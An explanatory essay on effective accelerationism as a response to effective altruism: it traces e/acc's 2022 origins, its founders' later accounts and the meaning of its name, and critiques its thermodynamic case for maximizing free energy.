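# Effective accelerationism as a mirror image of effective altruism

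## Effective altruism, AI safety and accelerationism before 2022

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose supporters want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as open competition can push it. A few pseudonymous Twitter users announced it in May 2022. Its name is a joke on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) still presents e/acc as a rejoinder to EA, with a policy of deregulating AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology.

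Critics disagree about how much e/acc took from effective altruism (EA), the movement it was responding to. If e/acc's founders borrowed only half of EA's name, the two movements are opponents, but if they also borrowed its way of reasoning about the future, the two may share an ideology and disagree mainly about the speed of technological development. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what EA, AI safety and accelerationism each were before e/acc's joking name linked them.

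### What effective altruists set out to do

Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name "effective altruism" (EA) on 3 December 2011, but they did not set an official definition. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the seventeen, later led the drafting of a definition for the general public, and he gave a more exact one in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). That paper defines EA as a research project and a practical project. The research project is to try to work out, with evidence and careful argument, how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. The practical project is to act on the findings.

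MacAskill adds that effective altruists tentatively understand "the good" in impartial and welfarist terms. On a welfarist view, what matters is how well lives go, so a rainforest or a painting matters for what it does for someone. Impartiality means that everyone's well-being counts equally. In MacAskill's formal version, two possible worlds with the same finite set of individuals are equally good if everyone in one can be paired one-to-one with someone equally well off in the other. For example, a world where Ann thrives and Ben suffers is as good as one where their situations are reversed.

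"Tentatively" means that this is a working assumption, which effective altruists would drop if they came to think that promoting something other than well-being did more good. In a 2015 survey of EA leaders, 52.5 percent wanted the definition to include impartiality and welfare, and 25 percent did not.

MacAskill insists on the assumption that the good means well-being because, without it, white supremacists who efficiently pursued their own idea of the good would count as effective altruists. Under this definition, someone who maximizes a goal unrelated to well-being is not practicing EA. This matters for e/acc because its founders replaced well-being with such a goal.

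MacAskill also denies that EA is utilitarianism under a new label. Effective altruists need not accept a duty to sacrifice their own interests, they have a strong norm against "ends justify the means" reasoning, and they need not believe that the good is simply the sum of everyone's well-being. (Many members are utilitarians all the same. In a 2017 survey 52.8 percent said they leaned that way.)

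Effective altruists look for problems to work on that are large, tractable and neglected. Their main causes are global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's current introduction to itself, illustrates the method with insecticide-treated bednets, which can save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries often spend over $1 million to save one. It also compares US pet shelters, which receive around $5 billion a year, with advocacy against factory farming, which receives $97 million although about 1,400 times as many animals pass through factory farms.

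### How longtermism led to AI safety

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism does not require this view, because the formal condition above compares only worlds with the same people in them and leaves open how to value people who might never exist. An effective altruist can therefore buy bednets without accepting longtermism.

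Longtermists usually argue that welfare counts equally whoever enjoys it, so a person's date of birth should not matter. The people still to come may vastly outnumber those alive now, so an event that wiped out humanity, or permanently destroyed most of the value its future could hold, would be about as bad as anything could be. Longtermists call the risk of such an event an existential risk, and they think reducing it even slightly would do enormous good.

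AI is one possible source of that risk. The leading AI companies aim to build systems that match or exceed people on all tasks. This goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does so across most intellectual work. Effective altruists argue that technological progress might then speed up dramatically and that, in the worst case, people could lose control of the systems and have as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. They also consider the problem neglected, because they estimate that a few thousand researchers work on keeping AI in line with human values, while hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, work on making it more powerful. A longtermist can still reject this argument by doubting that people would lose control or that caution would help.

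AI safety, research and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, is older than EA. As The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to these risks in 2005, six years before EA had a name. The discussion developed on the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong, among the "rationalists", an internet community focused on clear thinking and cognitive bias.

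Effective altruism added money and people to AI safety. The Open Philanthropy Project, the movement's main grant-making adviser, spent $43 million on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and people from the movement helped start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The remark in The New Atlantis that the people worried about AI "just weren't the ones driving its development" fits poorly with this history, since by 2022 some of them worked for the companies developing it.

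According to figures MacAskill gives, AI was still a minority interest within EA in 2017. Open Philanthropy spent about $281 million that year, 42 percent of it on global health and development and 15 percent on AI. In that year's survey of 1,843 members, 41 percent named extreme poverty as a top priority and 16 percent named AI. The survey was open to anyone, and some respondents evidently picked several causes, since the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The balance may have shifted by the time e/acc appeared five years later, but these figures suggest that EA was not simply a movement about AI risk.

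### Effective altruism's position in early 2022

EA was by then rich and well connected. As of 2019, MacAskill reports, more than 3,500 people had pledged at least a tenth of their income for life, and Good Ventures, a foundation committed to EA principles, had potential assets of $14 billion and gave away over $200 million a year. The Centre for Effective Altruism had advised the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the British prime minister's office. In early 2022 the movement also had the backing of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was the best-known example of "earning to give": making a fortune in order to donate it. (80,000 Hours, EA's career advice organization, recommended that path to only about 15 percent of altruistic graduates, but it drew much of the press.)

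EA was wealthy but not widely known. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, people outside Silicon Valley first began to hear of the movement as Bankman-Fried rose and fell. Within the industry, people vaguely respected AI safety. The New Atlantis compares technologists' support for it to a financier's support for the arts, which reflects goodwill more than serious engagement. A joke on EA's name in the spring of 2022 was therefore an insider's joke about a respected movement.

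The announcement of e/acc came six months before FTX collapsed in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, and the open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems followed in March 2023. Mother Jones was writing after all of these events when it described e/acc as a repudiation of the movement that the "disgraced crypto mogul" had backed. Bankman-Fried's disgrace cannot explain why anyone started e/acc, though it may well have helped e/acc find an audience later.

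### Accelerationism and the "/acc" labels

The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, a family of left- and right-wing theories that call for intensifying capitalism and technology. Its adherents often cite a 1972 passage in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari wondered whether the revolutionary path might lead further into the market instead of out of it, and proposed to "accelerate the process". The word "accelerationism" came from Benjamin Noys, a critic of the tendency, around 2010.

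The best-known theorist of accelerationism is the British philosopher Nick Land. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) explains the idea through two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a room that is too warm, while positive feedback amplifies it. Land sees capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other, faster and faster. In his account, this process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". The word "technocapital", which the founders of e/acc adopted, expresses this idea of markets and technology as one self-reinforcing process.

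In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism that would keep capitalism's technology but abandon capitalism. Land thought this was hopeless because, in his view, whatever reliably speeds society up is capital. On blogs and Twitter the two camps became known as l/acc and r/acc, for left and right. By early 2017 there was also u/acc, for "unconditional", whose adherents refused to attach any political program to acceleration. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) concedes that the standard complaint that u/acc lacks praxis (organized political action) is "exactly correct" in the usual left-wing sense of the word. Other variants followed (g/acc, bl/acc, z/acc), and by 2022 the naming convention was well established.

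Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. A footnote there credits Land with the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence. But "effective" is a strange word to put in front of "/acc", because Land thought the process needed nobody's help, and adherents of u/acc deliberately offered none. The founders write that one goal of e/acc is both to acknowledge the process and to "help its acceleration". In trying to help, e/acc is closer to EA than to u/acc.

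Writers from the older accelerationist scene were unimpressed by e/acc but disagreed about how to classify it. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Xenogothic calls it "a centrist accelerationism" and finds it funny that Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, more or less admitted this by describing e/acc as nonpartisan and himself as a moderate Democrat. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) describes e/acc as right accelerationism surviving in the upper levels of the corporate world. Noys also notes that violent far-right extremists use "accelerationism" in a separate sense, to mean provoking social conflict.

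### The people

"Beff Jezos" is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer. *Forbes* uncovered his identity in December 2023, and Fortune (2023) and other outlets then reported it. Verdon wrote the *Notes* with another founder, the pseudonymous bayeslord. They and two other pseudonymous users, zestular and creatine_cycle, wrote the newsletter that introduced e/acc in May 2022.

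Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did not publish "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" until October 2023. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes him as formalizing a position already made popular by posters like Beff Jezos, whom Andreessen named a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. The manifesto is poor evidence of what e/acc's founders meant in 2022, though it is good evidence of what the movement became.

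### Three senses of "mirror image"

People who call e/acc the mirror image of EA may have any of three things in mind.

A verbal inversion is an echo in wording: the founders kept "effective" and wrote "accelerationism" where "altruism" had been.

Effective altruists ask how to produce the most well-being, while Beff Jezos and bayeslord ask how civilization can capture the most free energy, the energy available to do work. This is a structural inversion, which keeps the form of an argument but changes a key term.

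A practical inversion means doing the opposite. According to Mother Jones, effective altruists give their money to charity, while accelerationists want all tech money reinvested in tech companies.

A pun is very weak evidence that the two movements are related, since anyone can parody a name without sharing any of its owners' beliefs. A structural inversion is better evidence, because two people who reason in the same way from different premises do have something in common, though MacAskill's point about white supremacists is a reason not to make too much of this. Practical inversions are evidence against a relationship, at least if the two sides would really do opposite things when it mattered.

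In the *Notes*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set e/acc against the "anti-AGI factions of EA". Mother Jones draws a much broader contrast, between e/acc and charity in general. The founders' text argues with the people whom longtermism had led to AI safety, not with effective altruists working on malaria nets or the welfare of caged hens. The claim that e/acc and EA share an ideology is also strongest for the AI safety group.

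According to the single-ideology reading, AI safety advocates and accelerationists hold variants of one ideology: they agree that advanced AI will decide the long-run future but disagree about how to bring it about. The best-known proponents of this reading are Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven futurist ideologies, including EA and longtermism.

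## How the name and the first texts were made in 2022

The origins of the name e/acc are fairly easy to date, because the people who coined it did so in public tweets. Business Insider nonetheless wrote that "its exact origins remain unclear", in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Effective X* that called e/acc a riff on effective altruism. It is harder to establish what the founders meant by the name. They wrote very little about EA in 2022 and talked about it much more in 2023, after the name had caught on, and people looking back on a successful joke may remember it as more planned than it was.

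### The tweets and the first post

*e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, reproduces the earliest known uses of the name. On 31 May 2022 creatine_cycle tweeted "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys, nbd" (no big deal) and tagged zestular, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Zestular, who also went by Swarthy, replied with the abbreviation e/acc and its full form, effective accelerationism. The archived page gives the time of that reply as 12:12 a.m.

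Beff Jezos tweeted the next day that the new philosophy came from machine-learning engineers who were fed up with "technocrats and authoritarians" trying to make themselves the gatekeepers of AI. "Help unleash the beast," he added, "or get out of the way." Anyone who knew EA would have noticed that the name resembled it, but Jezos was complaining about who controls AI, and he did not mention altruism, charity or the long-term future.

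He also tweeted a grander announcement, calling e/acc a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to The New Atlantis, he has since admitted that it was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or provocative message. Several users asked in reply, with a swear word, what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword.

Swarthy published a longer statement on 31 May, in a Substack newsletter called "swarthy's sensibles". Its ten numbered points are interspersed with friends' tweets and Nick Land's line that accelerationism is "simply the self-awareness of capitalism". The first point is that humanity's overarching goal is "to preserve the light of consciousness". Swarthy then argues that technology and markets are growing more powerful and that nobody can stop them. In Swarthy's view, advancing technology makes it easier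 to extinguish all conscious life in our part of the universe, but trying to stall progress has its own risks. Swarthy also argues that whoever first controls the settings of AI will have immense influence over the future of consciousness, and that people can still affect the outcome. The tenth point defines e/acc as ideas and practices that "seek to maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity" so that consciousness can flourish afterward. This singularity is the point toward which the self-reinforcing growth of markets and technology is supposedly heading.

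Much of this would sound familiar to longtermists, who also worry that some technology could end conscious life. Many of them also think that people alive now have unusual influence over an enormous future. They would disagree with Swarthy's conclusion, since he wanted to hasten the event that many of them feared.

Perhaps that is why Swarthy, as Know Your Meme reports, rejected the "misconceptions" that e/acc was the same as EA or right accelerationism. The name was less than a day old and few people could have had time to confuse it with either, so he was probably trying to prevent a confusion he expected.

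The tweets he included show that the others had already been thinking about the subject. On 30 May bayeslord had admitted to being "a bit apprehensive about all of this" but thought that the train wasn't slowing down and that "you cannot melt the GPUs". GPUs are the chips used to train AI models, and the remark is apparently a dig at Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had used melting them all as an example of a drastic way to stop dangerous AI. On 31 May Beff Jezos wrote that e/acc aimed to expand the scope of an optimization process that had created life and intelligence. So the physics-flavored theory that e/acc became known for was already circulating on the day the movement got its name.

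### The notes of July 2022

Jezos and bayeslord set out that theory six weeks later in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they published in Beff's Newsletter on 10 July 2022. Although Verdon later called it "the manifesto", the two founders introduce it as "quickly put together point-form notes" that followed a series of public and private conversations. They refer readers to Swarthy for "the original post".

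*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* consists of about three dozen notes, most of them a sentence long. The founders begin with the physics of how life arises and move on to evolution, intelligence, and companies and states, which they treat as larger organisms. They then describe capitalism as a form of intelligence and argue that top-down control of such a complicated system is bound to fail. Later notes are about spreading intelligence into space in non-biological form, and the last ones are replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists".

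EA comes up once, well past the halfway point. The founders write that over-regulating technology slows the advance of civilization, and they contrast their position with the "anti-AGI factions of EA". A footnote only spells out the abbreviation. They don't discuss charity, global poverty, animal welfare, utilitarianism or longtermism. They name the physicist Jeremy England, Ronald Fisher (for a theorem about natural selection), Nick Land and the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, but no effective altruist. They write more about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves, and criticize it for being too attached to the human form.

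The founders of e/acc start from thermodynamics, and their defense of markets would read much the same if EA had never existed. Removing the note about EA would not damage their argument, which depends almost entirely on the physics. This counts against the view that they built e/acc by inverting EA. If they had swapped the key terms in the case for EA, some of that case should be recognizable in the result.

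The silence about EA is weaker evidence than it seems, however. In the summer of 2022, the "AGI alarmists" whom the founders answer at the end were largely the AI safety researchers and rationalists whom EA had been funding, so the text has more to do with the AI safety part of EA than one mention suggests. Bayeslord later said that they had preferred to state their principles and let people who already knew the dispute recognize what they were about, rather than spend their time on "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals." If that is right, those readers would have recognized the connection to EA without being told.

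The notes therefore support only the claim that the founders were arguing against people in and around EA, and drew their own theory from physics, evolutionary biology and Land. Parts of that theory may still have the same form as EA's reasoning, since two groups can arrive at similar arguments separately or absorb them from the same intellectual circles. Showing this would require comparing the arguments one by one, because the founders didn't say in 2022 that they were reversing EA's arguments.

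### What the founders said in 2023

Beff Jezos and bayeslord told the story of the name in early 2023, in a Twitter Space (a live audio conversation) with Marc Andreessen and several others. The record is a volunteer's rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. It has gaps and many typing errors, and some speakers appear only as question marks, so the gist is more trustworthy than the exact wording. The founders were also recalling events from most of a year earlier, in friendly company, after the joke had succeeded.

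Jezos said he had met bayeslord and a few others in Twitter Spaces, where they discussed the meaning of life and the direction of civilization. They "started ripping on EAs and AI safety", and more broadly on what he called the "hallmonitor complex", people who want to control how others live. They bonded over this. EA was popular, so they "decided to troll them a bit". Jezos thought "Zesty" had come up with the name, which fits zestular's tweet of 31 May. Zesty was absent, and bayeslord explained that he was in an "off-cycle" from Twitter.

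Bayeslord remembered five or ten people, sometimes perhaps twenty, talking at three or four in the morning. Over a month or two, they worked out a set of beliefs that he thought many people already held but had no word for, and they gave it what he called "a joke label".

The two founders described several origins that night besides mocking EA. Jezos also traced e/acc to his own recovery from nihilism as a young physicist and, at another point, to talented engineers at big technology companies who felt crushed by bureaucracy. Bayeslord brought up the growing political influence of Sam Bankman-Fried and a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that had left him afraid of worldwide surveillance. Verdon gave another version in December 2023. He said that pessimism about technology had been spreading in late 2021 and early 2022 and that he had felt a responsibility to engineer "viral optimism"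 in response, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*.

These accounts are compatible, since people can start something for several reasons, but the evidence from 2022 doesn't support them all equally. Jezos's tweet of 1 June supports the story about engineers who resented being controlled. The 2022 evidence for the trolling story is the name itself and Swarthy's haste to deny that e/acc was EA. The trolling story is still believable, because founders of a serious philosophy might prefer to leave out that sort of origin, and because it explains why they put such an odd word in front of "accelerationism".

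In the conversation, Jezos called e/acc "an inverse design of a culture". "Inverse design" is an engineering term for starting with the behavior one wants and working backward to a structure that would produce it. An engineer might specify how a component should bend light, for example, and have a computer search for a shape that does so. Jezos, a physicist by training, used the phrase in this sense. He wanted faster technological progress, and he asked what kind of culture would bring it about from the bottom up. The phrase is easy to misread as an admission that he had inverted EA's culture.

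Jezos also designed e/acc partly to oppose the gloom he associated with AI safety. Just before this, bayeslord had complained that anyone trying to engineer the worst possible culture for improving the world would end up with the existing one. Jezos replied that e/acc was "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity" and said that clever friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much LessWrong.

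Verdon came closer to calling e/acc a mirror image in the December interview. He told Fridman that it had been important to have "a movement that is opposite to what was the mainstream narrative" in Silicon Valley, to widen the range of opinions there. He expected the best position to lie in the middle. This makes e/acc sound like a deliberate counterweight, and the academic paper *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) similarly describes the label as a "counterpoint" to an EA more focused on existential risk. But the interview took place a year and a half after the name was coined, and nothing in the tweets or the July notes suggests that Verdon was exaggerating to bring others to a middle position.

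### What "effective" meant

If the name was a joke, "effective" at first needed no meaning beyond its echo of EA. People nevertheless gave it several others.

For effective altruists, "effective" means more than doing some good. The movement's 2016 definition, quoted in *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (2022), gives the aim as benefiting others "as much as possible".

Swarthy's definition of e/acc is similar, since he also wanted to "maximize" something. In the 2023 conversation, Jezos turned this into career advice. He said people should find their "highest point" for accelerating the technocapital machine, and that this was why the movement was called effective accelerationism: "Be effective at how you contribute to the techno-capital machine." Effective altruists serve a different cause, but they ask almost the same question when choosing a career, namely where one person's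 limited time would count for most.

But the two movements would answer the question very differently. Jezos thought that people could judge from the market whether they had chosen well, because it rewards anyone who adds something of long-term use, as he believed it had rewarded Elon Musk. Effective altruists can't rely on that signal. A family that needs a bednet may be unable to pay for it, and caged hens and future generations can't pay for anything, so effective altruists use studies and estimates where an entrepreneur would use revenue. E/acc adopted the ambition in "effective" without the research project that MacAskill considers half of EA.

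A participant whom the transcript calls Amjad proposed another meaning, in which "effective" describes capitalism itself. Andreessen had been summarizing the old revolutionary idea of breaking capitalism by having more of it until its contradictions become unbearable. Amjad answered that for e/acc capitalism is "this thing that keeps giving". Andreessen agreed that it was "actually good", and Amjad said that this was "the effective aspect of effective accelerationism". In this sense, the word separates e/acc from accelerationists who hoped that speeding capitalism up would bring it down, and has nothing to do with EA. Neither man was among the four in the original tweets, so the exchange is evidence of how early supporters understood the name, but little evidence of why Swarthy chose it.

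The July notes also use the word "effective", perhaps by accident. The founders write that the universe favors civilizations that are "more effective at finding/extracting free energy", which makes effectiveness a property of whole civilizations, but they don't connect this to the name.

The name was probably chosen to echo "effective altruism", and the explanations came later. In a single conversation, Jezos said first that the group had been trolling EA and later that the name was about contributing effectively. Both explanations may be sincere, but only the trolling explains why the two names are so similar. The other meanings became useful when the name reached people who had never heard of EA. The technology critic Molly White observes in Citation Needed that both labels sound reasonable on the surface and let anyone who adopts them pose as a "deep-thinking do-gooder".

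### How a joke label became a creed

The parody depended on readers recognizing the original. The engineers and investors the founders wanted to reach knew EA, and perhaps found it a little sanctimonious. They could tell at once from the name which side e/acc was on, and the resemblance let four little-known accounts benefit from the fame of a rich movement.

Because the founders kept half of EA's name, they had to explain that e/acc was not a branch of EA, and writers still tend to introduce e/acc by describing EA first. At least one effective altruist has complained that the founders picked the name to mock effective altruists, which is more or less what Jezos said they had done. By July the founders were spelling out "EA" in a footnote, apparently expecting that some readers would not get the reference.

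For a while people mostly played with the label. On 19 June 2022 a Twitter user designed an e/acc flag whose stars stood for technology, the market, alignment (making AI do what people want) and "poasting", a joke spelling of posting. In late July someone else tweeted that the e/acc were blessed and would inherit the earth. By October, though, another user was describing a meetup where "an e/acc guy" had explained that the point was to let the robots win, murder us and explore the galaxy without us. The story may be embellished, and the view it describes isn't what the founders had written, but it suggests that some people had begun to explain e/acc to strangers in person as a doctrine.

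According to bayeslord, the beliefs were serious from the start and only the label was a joke. Founders have an obvious motive to say this afterward, but the timing gives his account some support. Swarthy had ten points ready on the day he coined the name, and Jezos was already writing about the optimization process behind life. They would probably have had less to say that week if they had invented the philosophy purely as a joke.

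Irony then protected those beliefs while the group was small. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his friends would "sneak in deep truths" inside jokes, and that hardly anyone can debate a cartoon frog or a drawing of Jeff Bezos in space and still feel dignified. Newcomers could also try out the label with little risk, since they could say it was only a joke if they were ridiculed.

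The founders disagree about whether they meant to be hard to understand. Bayeslord said at first that they had done it "unintentionally", because they were busy, and discovered only later that it left critics with less to attack. Verdon later said that they had "purposefully camouflaged" their ideas. Bayeslord's version seems more plausible for the spring of 2022, when the group had no reason to expect many critics. Earlier accelerationists had also written this way. Noys remarks in e-flux (2025) that the brief and aggressive form of their manifestos could leave a lot for the reader to work out.

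Verdon's view of Beff changed in a similar way. He told Fridman that at first he thought of Beff as "just the character", a voice for taking his own thoughts to a greater extreme. Then people who met him began to insist that he really was Beff, and he came to agree. He said the two identities had started to merge in his mind before *Forbes* connected them.

By early 2023 the label was attracting people who had no interest in the joke. Andreessen introduced himself in the Twitter Space as "an un-ironic accelerationist" and said he wasn't sure whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist. He said he wanted more technology and economic growth because society's main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation. When he asked whether that was e/acc, Jezos replied, "Nailed it." Andreessen mentioned neither thermodynamics nor effective altruism in his definition.

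## Energy instead of welfare as the thing to maximize

Guillaume Verdon based his case for e/acc on thermodynamics, though Marc Andreessen could explain the movement without mentioning it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon what was good and bad about effective altruism. Verdon began by approving of people who try to do good from first principles. He said both movements were trying to do good and were "arguing for which loss function we should use."

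In machine learning, a loss function is a formula that scores how badly a model is doing. Engineers train the model by adjusting it until the score is as low as possible. Whoever picks the loss function decides what counts as success, and a careless choice can have absurd results. For example, if engineers penalize a spam filter only for the spam it lets through, it can get a perfect score by blocking every email.

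Verdon said that EA's loss function was "hedons", or units of pleasure, with suffering counted as negative hedons. He thought it had "spurious minima", solutions that score well without being good, like the filter that blocks everything. One of his examples was reducing the pain of farmed shrimp, which seemed to him "not that productive". Another was wireheading, or producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, for instance with an implant. He thought scrolling TikTok forever would have much the same effect. He expected that people who did this would feel good for a while but stop being productive, and that decay and death would follow.

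He proposed measuring the progress of civilization by physical energy instead. Pleasure is subjective, and GDP depends on currencies whose value changes, but energy is an objective quantity that, in his view, "cannot be gamed".

This is the closest Verdon came to describing e/acc as EA with one term replaced. But in July 2022, he and bayeslord had instead derived the goal of maximizing energy from a theory of how life began.

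### The derivation of July 2022

Beff Jezos and bayeslord begin *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with "dissipative adaptation", an idea they take from the physicist Jeremy England. Dissipating energy turns it from a useful form into waste heat, which raises entropy (roughly, disorder). In their summary, matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, which helps it preserve and copy itself. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy.

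The founders apply this to life first. A living thing consumes free energy and gives off heat, and two living things consume more than one does, so they consider reproduction "more optimal" in thermodynamic terms. They treat evolution as a special case of the same principle. Intelligence lets organisms adapt faster, since an animal that can recognize patterns in its surroundings can find food without waiting generations for a better instinct. The founders suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain size and complexity.

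They write that "meta-organisms" such as companies and states compete for resources, and that under capitalism these resources typically go to the companies and institutions that are useful to civilization as a whole. They therefore regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that finds usable energy and uses it to maintain and grow civilization.

E/acc's proponents recommend a goal only after all this. They aim to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean embracing a thermodynamic bias toward larger and smarter civilizations.

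The founders' goal changes between their early and later notes. In the early notes, matter converts free energy into entropy, but in the later ones civilizations convert it "to utility", a word the founders never define. A forest fire and a hospital both turn free energy into heat, but the hospital does people far more good. If "utility" means usefulness to people, the founders have reintroduced something like welfare without saying so.

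### What Crooks and England showed

The founders say that dissipative adaptation comes from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that conflates several distinct results about systems in which heat keeps particles moving randomly.

A fluctuation-dissipation relation links a system's random motion to the resistance it meets when something pushes it. For example, the water molecules that knock a pollen grain about also slow it down if something drags it along. Einstein and Smoluchowski worked out the connection in the early twentieth century, as Cuneo, Jakšić and colleagues (2026) recount in *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* The classic relations hold at or near equilibrium, the state a system settles into when left alone.

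Christopher Jarzynski's equality of 1997 also holds far from equilibrium. Suppose an experimenter forces a system from one state to another many times, quickly and wastefully, and records the work W each time. Jarzynski showed that these records reveal ΔF, the difference in free energy between the two states at equilibrium:

average of e^(−W/kT) = e^(−ΔF/kT)

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The ordinary average of W is generally too high because some of the work is wasted, but averaging the exponential corrects for this exactly.

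Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, compared a process with the same process run backward. His example is a gas in a cylinder. In the forward process a piston compresses the gas at a steady rate, and in the reverse process it moves back out at the same rate. If ω is the entropy that a single run produces, then

P_forward(+ω) / P_reverse(−ω) = e^ω

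When ω is 10, in units where k equals 1, a compression that produces 10 units of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as an expansion that reduces entropy by the same amount. This is why a film of a breaking glass looks wrong in reverse.

Jarzynski's equality follows from Crooks's relation in a few lines, and physicists have derived fluctuation-dissipation relations from close relatives of it, so the founders' label is a small mistake. Their bigger mistake is concluding that the universe favors futures with more dissipation, because Crooks compared a path only with its own reverse. A ball is much more likely to roll down the north side of a hill than back up it, but this doesn't determine whether it will go down the north side or the south. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) raises the same difficulty about dissipative adaptation and calls the concept "still somewhat controversial".

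England did try to compare different futures. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) compares how likely two outcomes are for matter that receives energy from an outside source. In its equation, an outcome is more likely if more microscopic arrangements of the particles count as that outcome, and if no high barriers separate it from the starting point. The paper measures these barriers by how easily the system could go back. An outcome is also more likely if the paths leading to it give off more heat on average, and less likely if the amount of heat varies a lot from path to path.

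E/acc's founders kept only the part of England's equation about heat. Suppose that outcome A gives off 10 units more heat than outcome B, that B has an advantage of 15 in how easily the system can go back, and that the other two terms are equal. The equation adds these terms as logarithms, so B leads by 5 and is e^5, or about 150, times as likely as A, even though A gives off more heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but points out that the term for going back is practically impossible to calculate for something like a planet. Predicting whether life will arise there still requires studying the chemistry.

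Perunov and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, matter tends to end up in states that it reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy. But the matter need not keep absorbing energy once it gets there. Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated 20 particles that formed and broke springlike bonds while an outside force shook one of them. When stretched bonds were hard to break, the particles settled into networks that resonated with the shaking and absorbed more energy than the random networks that formed without shaking. When stretched bonds were easy to break, the resonating networks tore themselves apart, and the remains absorbed less energy than random networks.

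A wine glass behaves in the second way if a singer hits the right note. It absorbs energy until it shatters, and the pieces then absorb very little. England used a similar image in 2015, in a passage that a commenter on the LessWrong critique quotes. E/acc has to assume that dissipation will keep increasing, but England wrote that we can't assume this in general, because the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards".

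England's physics is still respectable. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, used another method to rederive a central relation from England (2012), *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, and judged that it rested on serious physical ideas. England had calculated the least heat that an organism must give off to copy itself. He estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times this minimum, and he found that efficiency remarkable. The founders of e/acc, by contrast, describe producing entropy faster as an improvement.

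Even England's result about copying may be narrower than it looks. Kolchinsky (2024) argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that the result doesn't tie an organism's heat output to how fast its population grows and dies off. England's calculation concerns a bacterium that turns back into the nutrients it came from. Real bacteria decay into waste products through a separate process, and no general law connects the two processes.

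The founders' theory is in most trouble when they apply it to the whole universe. The LessWrong critique points out that England's equation is for systems that receive energy from outside, as the Earth does from the sun, and that nothing we know of supplies energy to the universe as a whole. Even on Earth, sunlight eventually turns into heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare ground. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth does and has no life. (A commenter thought that a tree does dissipate more than bare soil, and the critic replied that this depends on details such as the color of the soil.)

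Most of the entropy that matter produces comes from black holes. The critic imagines a civilization that uses all the energy of the Milky Way. If it prevented two black holes, each three times as heavy as the sun, from merging, it would prevent more entropy than it could produce in three trillion years. Civilizations would therefore be a poor way for the universe to maximize entropy.

### From a tendency to a duty

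Even if the founders were right about the physics, they would still have to explain why anyone should help the process along. As the philosopher David Hume pointed out, facts alone don't establish what people ought to do. Such a conclusion also requires a premise about what is good.

In the July notes, the founders move from "is" to "ought" right after the passage on capitalism, when they make it a goal of e/acc to help the process along. The notes before this describe how they think the world works. The missing premise is a value judgment that no equation in thermodynamics supports. Verdon supplied it in 2023, when he told Fridman that the process "is good and we should keep it going" and called this the core thesis.

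A commenter on the notes illustrated the problem with a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer, saying it is the "will of the universe" that she die and return her nutrients to the soil. He then spends the rest of the visit explaining the nitrogen cycle. Everything he says about nitrogen may be true, but it has no bearing on whether he should treat her.

Fridman put a milder version of the worry to Verdon, asking whether people should distrust any attempt to reduce human experience to an equation. Verdon replied that people have to obey gravity whether or not they believe in it, and he thought the same was true of thermodynamics.

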